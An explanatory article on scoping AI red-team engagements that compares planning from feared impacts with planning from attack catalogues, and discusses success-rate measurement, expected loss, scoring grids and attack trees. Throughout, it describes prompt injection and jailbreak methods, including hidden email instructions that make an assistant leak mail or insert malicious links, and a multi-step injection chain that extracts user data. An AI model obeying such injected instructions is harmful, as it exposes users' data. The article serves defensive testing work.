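# Impact-first and technique-first scoping of AI red-team operations

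## What a red-team engagement is and where its plan can start

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find its failures before anyone else does. The attackers are called the red team. An engagement is a single bounded operation against a named system, with a plan, a budget, rules and a final report. No engagement has time to try everything, so its planners must choose what to try. They can start with the harm the sponsors fear (impact-first scoping) or with a list of known attack methods (technique-first scoping).

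In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red teaming" to a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follow the practice through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI. They think that in AI it has narrowed from questioning whole plans to looking for flaws in models. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found the term so loosely defined that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

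Red teaming differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method that testers can use to rank ten models. A red team has no fixed items and can base each attempt on what the last one revealed. Microsoft's AI Red Team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team writes that benchmarks make comparison easy but measure only harms that somebody has already defined, while red teaming takes far more human effort but can find new kinds of harm. In one operation, the team connected a persuasive new model to speech software to test whether it could run scams by voice.

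Red teaming still needs some of the discipline of a benchmark. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, lists detailed instructions, rules of engagement and a rule for recognising a violation among the requirements. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), piloted an evaluation programme that combines red teaming, model testing and field testing, but it kept red teaming separate from the other two. In field testing, people use the system under realistic conditions.

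### A model, a product and a system

Researchers at the AI company Scale distinguish three kinds of red-team target. A model is the trained neural network, a product is an application built on a model, and a system is the product together with its users and surroundings. In their example, ChatGPT's underlying model is the model, an educational app that runs on it is the product, and a university student using that app is part of the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead sort their own targets into only models and systems, and count any app or feature that contains a model as a system.

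The distinction matters because the same model can do very different damage depending on where it is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a language model that helps with creative writing to the same model summarising patient records. A product also has parts that a model lacks. When the Microsoft team examined a video-processing application, it found an outdated media component that let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. Testing the model alone would not have exposed this flaw. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems are models wrapped in many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part, whichever layer it is in.

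Some failures also take time to develop. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. An attacker can plant misleading material early in a session that biases the agent's later actions, without any single step looking suspicious. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists this among the failures that testing the model alone will not reveal.

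### From commission to report

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an engagement into fifteen steps. First, the managers of the AI system or the security department write a proposal setting out the purpose, threats, schedule and cost, and senior management decides whether to go ahead. They then arrange the budget and staff, and hire an outside firm if they lack the skills.

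The host organisation and the red team also need rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host define the scope, the attackers it worries about and how it wants the results reported, and that it give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. They recommend that the red team use its experience to help shape the rules, and then follow them.

Next the team studies its target by collecting diagrams of how information flows into and out of the model. It also finds out who supplied the model, which databases or web pages the model draws on, what permissions its plug-ins have and which filters are already in place. The planners decide how much inside knowledge the attackers should have: none (a black-box test), a lot (a white-box test) or something in between. They also choose whether to attack the live service, which can disturb real users, or a copy, which may behave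 differently. Before testing starts, everyone agrees whom to call if something breaks.

Two kinds of planning document guide the attack phase. A risk scenario briefly describes where a threat arises in the system being tested and what harm follows. An attack scenario sets out the specific steps the team will try in order to cause that harm. In one example from the Japanese guide, a model writes operating-system commands for another program to execute. The risk scenario is that an outsider gets their own commands executed, shuts the system down and costs the company sales. The attack scenario specifies the environment, the point of entry and the combination of methods.

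The team tests individual prompts first, then the whole system, and keeps logs throughout. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the team must decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt. After testing, it analyses the results, circulates a draft report and delivers a final one. Each failure it has demonstrated and reported is called a finding. The system's owners draw up fixes, which are checked in a follow-up.

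Engagements are less orderly in practice. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and identified four activities: guessing at the risks, designing tests, attacking, and proposing remedies. Red teaming often began only after developers had finished the software, when a finding about the basic design is hard to act on. One interviewee recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders had better win.

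The scope of an engagement is the set of failures, parts of the system, attackers and methods it will cover. Teams have to set it early because they have limited time to test an unlimited range of possible inputs. The Japanese institute acknowledges that exhaustive testing is difficult for anything that accepts natural language, and advises teams to choose what to test based on the actual risks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

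If a red team considers 20 attack methods, 10 harms and 5 places where text can enter a product, it has 1,000 combinations to test. Ten attempts at each makes 10,000. At two minutes an attempt, one person would need about eight working weeks and would have tried only one wording of each attack. Automation allows more attempts in the same time, and Microsoft's team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, partly for that purpose, but somebody still has to specify what the tool should look for.

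Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". Here, coverage means the share of a stated list of harms or methods that an engagement has tested. A report without findings therefore means little to a reader who does not know the scope. Even within that scope, the Japan AI Safety Institute warns, real attackers may still succeed after every attack in the exercise has failed.

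### Five parts of a vulnerability

Ways of choosing a scope are easier to compare with a standard description of what a red team is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues break a vulnerability into five parts, and the table applies this breakdown to two of their examples.

| Part | What it covers | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email | A program that turns text into pictures |
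| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | A scammer | An average user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to reproduce it | An email that carries hidden instructions for the assistant | Ordinary requests for pictures of people at work, with no gender given |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the failure possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Bias in the model |
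| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |

In the email case, a scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction. When the user asks the assistant for a summary, the model receives the text, follows the hidden instruction, and includes a malicious link in the summary. The impact depends on whether the user clicks the link and where it leads, so a red team that stops once the link appears has demonstrated the weakness but only assumed that it leads to harm.

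This attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives everything as text. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request are joined in one string, and documents that the application fetches are text too. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives inside content that the model reads, such as the scammer's email. Sinha and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack that forces a model to produce content against its own safety policies. The two terms overlap. For example, the Japanese guide classifies role-play, a familiar way of talking a model out of a refusal, as a form of direct prompt injection.

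The actor need not be an attacker. For the image generator, the Microsoft team wrote prompts about everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each one 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. In another operation, team members played distressed users who turn to a chatbot after a bereavement or with thoughts of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it by accident than when someone has deliberately elicited it. Such cases are hard to describe with any list of attacks. The only catalogue entry the team could attach to the image-generator case was access to the model through its programming interface, which describes how the testers connected and has no bearing on the gender stereotypes.

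### Planning from either end

An attack runs from the actor to the impact, but a red team can plan it in the opposite order. Suppose the company behind the email assistant is most afraid of outsiders reading its clients' correspondence. An impact-first planner starts there and asks what would have to happen just before. The assistant might send the text out, a user might click on something that sends it, or someone might break into the mail store. The planner then asks who could start each path and how. The planner includes indirect prompt injection because it could open the first two paths, and also includes a stolen password, though it has nothing to do with AI. The planner leaves out a method for copying the model because it wouldn't expose anyone's mail.

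A technique-first planner starts with a catalogue, which is a published, structured list of techniques, weaknesses or failure types. MITRE ATLAS, for example, covers attacks on AI systems. The planner picks the entries that could apply to an email assistant, such as indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks and copying the model. The team tries each one, records how often it works, and only then considers what harm a success could do. An injection that works nine times in ten is alarming if the assistant can send mail by itself, but much less so if the assistant can only display plain text to a user who ignores it.

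Impact-first scoping means choosing feared impacts and working back to the paths and techniques that could cause them. Technique-first scoping means choosing techniques from a catalogue, trying them, and then asking what harm each success could do. One can tell the plans apart by their reasons for dropping a technique. An impact-first planner drops it if it leads to no harm on the list, while a technique-first planner drops it if it cannot be tried on the target. Either kind of plan can target a bare model or a whole deployed system.

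Few real plans start only from impacts or only from techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from impacts, but they also map their attacks to MITRE's catalogues whenever they can. Microsoft says that red teams must cover the new categories in its list of agent failures, and that builders should ask whether, and under what conditions, each category on the list could occur in their own system.

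The people Ren and colleagues interviewed started from developers' hints, talks with clients, the behaviour of aggressive users one firm had recruited as testers, or managers' checklists. One of them worked through a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any. Such a list of forbidden outputs fits neither definition well. The interviews show that red teamers in industry seldom decide the plan alone, but negotiate it with developers and clients, whose priorities limit what the team may test. The study cannot show how common each starting point is, since it covers seventeen interviews in one country, more than half of them with people who had under a year's experience.

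## What ties a finding to deployment risk

A red team may hand over a report with thirty findings, far more than the owner can fix at once. Some describe failures that could hurt users next week, while others could only happen in a test. Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system as its owner has configured it and as people use it. To compare impact-first with technique-first scoping, one needs a way to tell how much a finding bears on that risk. Five tests can serve as the yardstick:

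1. The deployed configuration allows the failure.
2. A plausible actor would try it, or would run into it by accident.
3. Harm follows.
4. The harm goes beyond what the actor could do without the system.
5. The owner can act on the report.

A finding that fails any of the first four criteria adds little to deployment risk. If it meets those four but fails the last, it describes a real danger that the report does not reduce.

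### Configuration, actor and harm

Many owners place filters before and after the model, so a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against the product. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks with such filters in place and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. They think earlier studies, which attacked models alone, may have overestimated how often the attacks would work in practice.

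How often an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the choice of safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model, but only 3% once the researchers added a guard model, a second model that screens for harmful text. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. But a team can't assume that a good filter will hold. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues used an automated attack against the filters that protect three models made by their own company, Anthropic. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of their harmful biology requests got through.

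Real attackers tend to use simpler methods than researchers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector, in which the attackers relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Their explanation is that most models take little effort to jailbreak, so attackers have no reason to use a more demanding method. A finding that needs heavy computation and full access to the model therefore fails the second test, unless the potential gain would attract an attacker who has both.

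In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of the survey sample had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons, so a jailbreak attempt is weak evidence of harmful intent.

For the third test, a team attacking the email assistant could plant a dummy client record and check whether the text leaves the mailbox.

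### Harm beyond what is available elsewhere

Some jailbreaks only make a model explain what anybody could look up. Sinha and colleagues report criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring other ways to get the same content, such as a web search. To apply the fourth test, a team compares what the actor can do using the system with what they could do using a search engine, ordinary software and other AI models. The difference may lie in time, money, skill or scale. For example, advice on winning a stranger's trust is available in any library, but a machine that could phone thousands of strangers at once would give a scammer a new capability. For accidental harm to an innocent user, the team compares the outcome with what would have happened to that user without the system.

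This test matters most for findings about harmful text. It matters less when an assistant leaks a client's correspondence, because the attacker probably had no other easy way to get it, so nearly all of the harm counts toward deployment risk.

Harmful text also has to be accurate to be of much use, and researchers once had good reason to think jailbroken answers were often inaccurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested models that had learned to refuse harmless, easily checked questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics. Attacks that got past the refusals made the answers less useful.

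Zhu and colleagues measured how much jailbreaking reduces a model's performance, using 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and five multiple-choice science tests. When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length, and 2% under the most effective attack. Losses were generally larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks.

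Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for a real harmful project. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers of frontier models not to count on jailbreaks making the answers worse, and a red team testing a strong model shouldn't count on it either. But an accurate answer may be easy to find elsewhere, as the answer to a textbook question is in the textbook.

### What the owner can do with a report

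OpenAI (2026) pays outside researchers for safety reports through a bounty programme whose rules resemble several of the five tests. A prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by agents must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information do not qualify. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and the owner can take specific steps to fix it. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations.

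A team can act on a red-team report without repairing the model. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and they recommend layers of defence around the model. After Microsoft's red team found the outdated component in the video application, the engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network to limit the damage from another flaw of the same kind. Even if nobody can train a model to ignore injected instructions, the owner of an email assistant can require the user's approval before it sends mail.

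### Why attack success rate is not risk

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or program judges successful. Many published rates are instead the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked, which can be far higher.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They argue that many published comparisons fail one condition or the other.

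Findings often fail the first condition because of the number of tries. One study reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an older one, but it sampled 392 answers to each request for the new method and one for the older method. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, a small model. When they increased the randomness of its answers, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

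Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two jailbreak techniques in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by changing the number and arrangement of tries. Rewording a request beat wrapping it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32% under the first settings, but lost by 16% to 66% under the second.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less widely used languages and gave them to three small models. A program that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing counted 2.7%. In a sample of 50 answers from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

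Some judges are better than a phrase list, but researchers disagree about how good they are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels, and the best matched the labels on 92% of one dataset and 95% of another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench judge, which both studies tested, matched human labels on 88% of Mu's first dataset. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it matched them on only 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's.

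One likely reason is that people in the second study labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. This can't be the full explanation, because Mu's second dataset had no refusals either. The two studies also used different attacks and different definitions of success. A red team should therefore check its judge against human labels on answers from its own target. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked lowest after correction for false alarms.

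A judge can also distort a comparison between two systems while being equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% on both systems. On system A, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. On system B, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. System A looks less safe even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems.

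The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They also considered ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate gives trivial and grave outcomes the same weight. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to hijack an AI agent into doing five things it shouldn't, with an average success rate of 57%. The least serious was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and emailing the user a ransom demand.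 CAISI warns that stealing a large amount of data deserves attention even when it seldom works.

### A formula for expected loss

A simple formula brings back what the success rate leaves out:

expected loss = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (1 − s) × L

Here n is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds, so the part in square brackets is the chance of at least one success. The chance that somebody stops a successful attack before it does harm is s, and L is the loss if nobody stops it, counting only harm the attacker could not have caused by other means. The formula treats the attack as over after its first success, whether or not somebody stops it.

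If a method extracts a client's correspondence from the email assistant in 1% of tries, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 86.6%. If a leak would cost $500,000 and the security staff have an even chance of stopping it, the expected loss is 0.866 × 0.5 × $500,000, or about $217,000.

A jailbreak that works 60% of the time but yields only freely available text has an L of zero, so its expected loss is zero however often people use it. Even if each success cost the owner $200 in complaints, 200 tries would produce about 120 successes and a $24,000 loss, roughly a ninth of the loss from the leak, which works 1% of the time. Ranking findings by success rate would put the jailbreak far above the leak.

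OpenAI's requirement that agent hijacks work half the time would exclude the 1% method. The rule makes sense for staff who have to confirm reports from strangers, but it is a poor guide to risk. Red teams can easily miss such a method too, since a team that stopped after 100 tries would see no success 37% of the time. Persistent attackers get many more chances. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

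An owner can reduce the loss without making the model more resistant. If the email service blocked an attacker after 20 tries, the chance of at least one success would drop to 18% and the expected loss to about $46,000, although the success rate per try would still be 1%. Better monitoring would raise s, but some attacks leave little to notice. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, attacks on the user often succeeded while the agent also finished the user's task, so a check on whether the task was done would have missed them.

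The assumption of equal, independent tries is the weakest part of the formula. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, every attack would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. Some tasks evidently stayed hard despite repeated tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to trigger a failure. It estimates the worst cases in a large deployment from how the highest failure probabilities grow in a small test, because an average would hide them.

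Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for one model and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

All four inputs are partly guesses. Planners who cannot put numbers on them can instead rank likelihood and severity as high, medium or low. Either way, they have to consider loss and detection, which a success rate does not measure.

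### When a harmless finding is one step in a chain

A team that applied the five tests strictly would discard findings that do no damage alone but help an attacker do damage. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the team first used prompt injections in a less widely used language to identify a system's internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. A team that judged the list of function names in isolation might have dropped it because the list alone is harmless. Sinha and colleagues make the more general point that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

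The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify counting every harmless finding as a deployment risk, because people can imagine a disaster at the end of almost any chain. The third test should therefore require that harm follows, either directly or through further steps the team has demonstrated on the deployed system. The other four tests then apply to the chain as a whole. If the remaining steps are too dangerous to try or fall outside the agreed scope, the team should name them, give its evidence for each and mark the finding as provisional.

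The chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances of its steps, each given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose function names leak in 90% of attempts, the injection then produces a working script 20% of the time, and that script gets data out 50% of the time. The full chain then works in 9% of attempts, so p in the formula is 0.09.

The leak's importance depends on whether the attacker needs it. If the function names also appear in public documentation, an attacker can skip the first step and succeed 10% of the time, so plugging the leak would not help. If the names are secret and the script cannot work without them, plugging the leak stops this attack. The owner could also leave the leak in place and stop the assistant from running scripts.

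An attack chain that causes no harm today may become dangerous when the system changes. For example, leaked function names do little damage until the owner gives the assistant a tool that runs code. Red teams should record such findings and retest them whenever the system gains a new tool or permission.

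## Planning from feared consequences, step by step

A team can use the five tests to sort its findings after an engagement, but by then it has already spent its time. An impact-first planner considers possible harms before the engagement starts. The hard parts are listing those harms, deciding which deserve the most attention, and working out how someone could cause them.

### Microsoft's two questions

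In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues advised red teams to start from possible downstream impacts and work backwards to the paths an adversary could take. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings tied to real risks than starting from attack strategies. Since impacts are hard to foresee, they suggest asking what the system can do and where people use it.

Asking what the system can do mostly removes attacks from the plan. For example, an attacker can disguise a forbidden request in base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random characters. A large model can often read the encoded request and may obey it, while a small model may not understand it. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the small model "capability constrained" and think that testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste resources. By the same reasoning, a small model that knows little about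 chemical or biological weapons may not need a test for that danger. Useful abilities can also be weaknesses. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak.

Planners can rank harms by asking where people use the system. The same model can help write short stories or summarise patient records. An invented detail is harmless in a story, but an invented dose in a medical summary could injure someone. A planner with two weeks to test both products should spend most of that time on the medical summaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a system doesn't have to be state of the art to do harm.

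The advice rests on experience from more than 80 operations, but nobody compared the findings with those of a second team that tested the same products by planning from a list of attacks. Skilled testers might do well from either starting point, and Microsoft chose which five case studies to publish in the paper. The advice is therefore the opinion of experienced testers, and it doesn't show how much difference the starting point makes.

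### From a system map to risk scenarios

Microsoft's paper leaves readers to work out most of how to plan backward from a feared consequence. Version 1.10 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide sets out a procedure for doing so. The institute wrote this version, dated March 2025 and still the latest it lists, after red-teaming a system that looks up documents before it answers.

The planner starts from the information-flow diagrams the team has already collected. Some products contain several models, such as one that writes search queries and another that writes answers, and the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends showing each one separately.

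Next, the planner lists the information that needs protection. For the email assistant, this would include the clients' correspondence and the address book. The planner also confirms whether the system needs a high, medium or low level of safety under each of seven headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, and robustness. A system that handles no personal information, for instance, doesn't need a high level for privacy.

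The risk scenarios come out of a group discussion in which people with different jobs answer different questions:

- The attack planner points out the parts of the system that look vulnerable and outlines possible attacks.
- Data scientists and security staff judge how feasible each attack is, what it requires, and how far the damage would spread.
- The system's managers, experts in the business and the risk department estimate what the damage would mean for the organisation and its users.

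In the guide's example of a model that writes operating-system commands, the business damage could include lost sales, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. The institute suggests inventing typical users, because it is easier for the group to imagine what a particular person might type and how an answer might hurt them. The leader then decides which scenarios to test and records the reasons. If the scenarios don't cover all seven headings, the group writes more.

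The procedure is partly technique-first. Planners list assets early, but each row of the Japan AI Safety Institute's planning table begins with a vulnerable part of the system and an attack technique, and the business impact comes several columns later. The institute advises planners to find those techniques in published lists, such as the OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications, which ranks common vulnerabilities. A harm that matches no listed vulnerability could therefore go unrecorded unless someone raises it in the discussion. A planner who wants to work strictly backwards can fill in the impact column first.

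### From risk scenarios to attack scenarios

The attack planner now turns each chosen risk scenario into one or more attack scenarios. The planner first sorts the components into commercial services, open-source software and in-house work, because the team can usually examine a commercial model only from the outside. The planner then picks the environment and the points of entry.

The institute describes three obstacles that an attack must overcome. First, the attacker has to get malicious input past the filters in front of the model, or plant it in something the model reads. Second, the model has to produce harmful output. Third, that output has to get past any later checks and do damage. In an attack on the email assistant, a hidden instruction would get through the spam filter, the model would draft a message containing a client's correspondence, and the application would send it. A team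 that follows an attack past all three obstacles tests the product as its owner has configured it, and can see whether harm follows.

The team then ranks its attack scenarios by the time and money available and checks them for legal, ethical and social problems. The institute wants the report to include high-risk scenarios even if the team decides not to run them.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

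The Japan AI Safety Institute offers a grid for choosing among risk scenarios. The grid scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 each and adds the two scores.

| | High feasibility (3) | Medium feasibility (2) | Low feasibility (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact (3) | 6, high | 5, high | 4, medium |
| Medium impact (2) | 5, high | 4, medium | 3, medium |
| Low impact (1) | 4, medium | 3, medium | 2, low |

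Feasibility is high if an attacker needs no special knowledge and can use common tools. It is medium if the attacker needs basic technical knowledge and must adapt existing methods somewhat, and low if the attacker needs advanced expertise, a new method or special access. A direct leak of confidential information has high impact, a partial leak has medium impact, and a minor fault that staff can handle in normal operations has low impact.

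Suppose only an expert could make the email assistant leak everything, while someone with basic skills could get part of a client's file. Adding impact and feasibility gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the full leak and 2 + 2 = 4 for the partial leak, so they tie. Multiplying gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the full leak ranks below the partial one. The institute's material is inconsistent about which method to use, because its grid adds the scores but a column heading in its Japanese spreadsheet reads "impact × feasibility". The institute says the calculation is only an example and that organisations may use their own.

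The right calculation depends on what the scores stand for. Suppose low, medium and high feasibility mean a 0.1%, 1% and 10% chance of a successful attack in a year, and low, medium and high impact mean losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The expected loss is then 0.1% × $1 million = $1,000 for the full leak and 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 for the partial leak. Adding scores works when every step up either scale multiplies the probability or loss by the same factor, so the tie is correct here.

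If the full leak would instead cost $100 million, its expected loss would be $100,000, a hundred times that of the partial leak, but its scores would still be 3 and 1. Adding the scores would still produce a tie, and multiplying them would still rank the full leak second. With only three levels, losses of very different sizes can get the same impact score.

The grid also does little to shorten a list of scenarios. Five of its nine combinations are medium, and a note in the institute's spreadsheet sets medium as the minimum rating for adoption, which would exclude only scenarios that are low on both scales. The institute suggests that a team may calculate the impact score by adding up the levels of the safety headings that a scenario affects. A scenario that affects one high-level heading then gets 3 points, while one that affects two medium-level headings gets 4, so a harm that affects many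 concerns slightly can outrank a grave harm to one. A team can avoid some of these problems by keeping the two scores separate and discussing every high-impact scenario before it looks at feasibility.

### Attack trees

Security engineers were working backwards from harm long before language models. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised one method, the attack tree, in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the planner keeps asking what would bring it about. At an OR point, any one of the branches is enough. At an AND point, the attacker needs all of them. Here is a small tree for the email assistant, with invented costs to the attacker:

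- **Goal: an outsider reads a client's correspondence (OR)**
  - Hijack the assistant (AND)
    - Get a message past the spam filter: $100
    - Write a hidden instruction that makes the assistant send the mail out: $2,000
  - Log in as an employee (AND)
    - Buy a stolen password: $50
    - Defeat the second login check: $5,000
  - Bribe an employee: $20,000

The planner adds costs at an AND point and takes the cheapest branch at an OR point. Hijacking the assistant costs $2,100, logging in costs $5,050 and bribery costs $20,000, so an attacker who wants to save money will hijack the assistant.

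Suppose the owner now requires the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, and tricking a user into approving would cost the attacker another $4,000. Hijacking then costs $6,100, so the stolen password becomes the cheapest route at $5,050. The fix adds $4,000 to the cost of hijacking but only $2,950 to the cost of getting the correspondence, because the attacker can switch to the stolen password. A red team that tested only attacks on the model would have missed this.

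A red team can use the tree to see which tests go together. For example, writing a hidden instruction that works is only a partial result until the team also gets one past the spam filter. The tree can't reveal missing branches, and its costs are guesses.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a more demanding version for power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. Its *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* (CCE) assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get in. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) also assume that the attacker has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of money. There is then little point in asking how likely a break-in is, so they rank events by their consequences.

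The work has four phases:

1. **Consequence prioritization.** The team agrees on what counts as a disaster, such as an outage on the transmission network that costs more than $1 million to repair. It then lists events that would qualify, removes those that nobody could cause through computers, and scores the rest.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Starting from the equipment that would have to fail, the team works backwards and collects everything an attacker would need to know about it, including details held by suppliers.
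3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack from the attacker's side: how to reach each target, what to do there, and when and how to set it off.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** Engineers first try to make the physical damage impossible through changes to equipment or procedures. If they can't, they use the attack plan to decide where to watch for intruders.

The first phase uses finer scores than the Japanese grid. Experts rate each event as 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria and weight the criteria from 1 to 3. In the laboratory's example, a power interruption at a new plant disabled the control system. The oil pumps failed to start, and the steam turbine lost its lubricating oil while still slowing down. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost $30 million in income.

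| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration of outage | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Spread across equipment | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **38 of 70 (54%)** |

Teams consider likelihood again in the third phase. Any one event can be caused in many ways, and the laboratory tells teams to concentrate on the most plausible. It pictures these ways as branches of a tree that join on the way down to the trunk. The places where they join are choke points, which an attacker cannot avoid. Requiring approval before the email assistant sends mail is a defence at a choke point, because every hijack that sends mail through the assistant has to get past it, however the attacker words the instruction. The team has already chosen its disasters by this stage, so a low guess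 about feasibility can't remove one from the list.

The laboratory's assumption about attackers fits language models quite well. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that anyone who gives a model untrusted input must assume it could produce any output, including any private information in that input. A red team that accepts this could spend less time proving that an injection can work and more time finding out what a hijacked assistant could do. The team could even replace the model's output with a harmful message and see whether the application sends it. This test would show the owner whether the later safeguards work, though it wouldn't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

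The method takes a great deal of work. The file from the second phase would be very useful to an attacker, so the laboratory requires a plan for protecting it before the team starts collecting. Assuming a rich and expert attacker is reasonable for a national power grid, which foreign governments might target. For a shop's chatbot, the same assumption could lead the team to prepare for an attacker it will never face, and some of its findings would then fail the test of a plausible actor.

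### Harms that nobody imagined

A planner who works backwards from consequences can only plan tests for the ones they have thought of. If the email assistant's planners list only leaked mail and malicious links, they will not test whether the assistant tends to leave polite complaints out of its summaries, which could cause the company to miss a legal deadline.

One reply is to look for harms in more places. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to collect events caused by human error, engineering failures and natural disasters, and only then ask whether an attacker could cause something similar. The turbine accident is an example. This should work well in an industry with decades of accident reports, but less well for AI products that are a year or two old.

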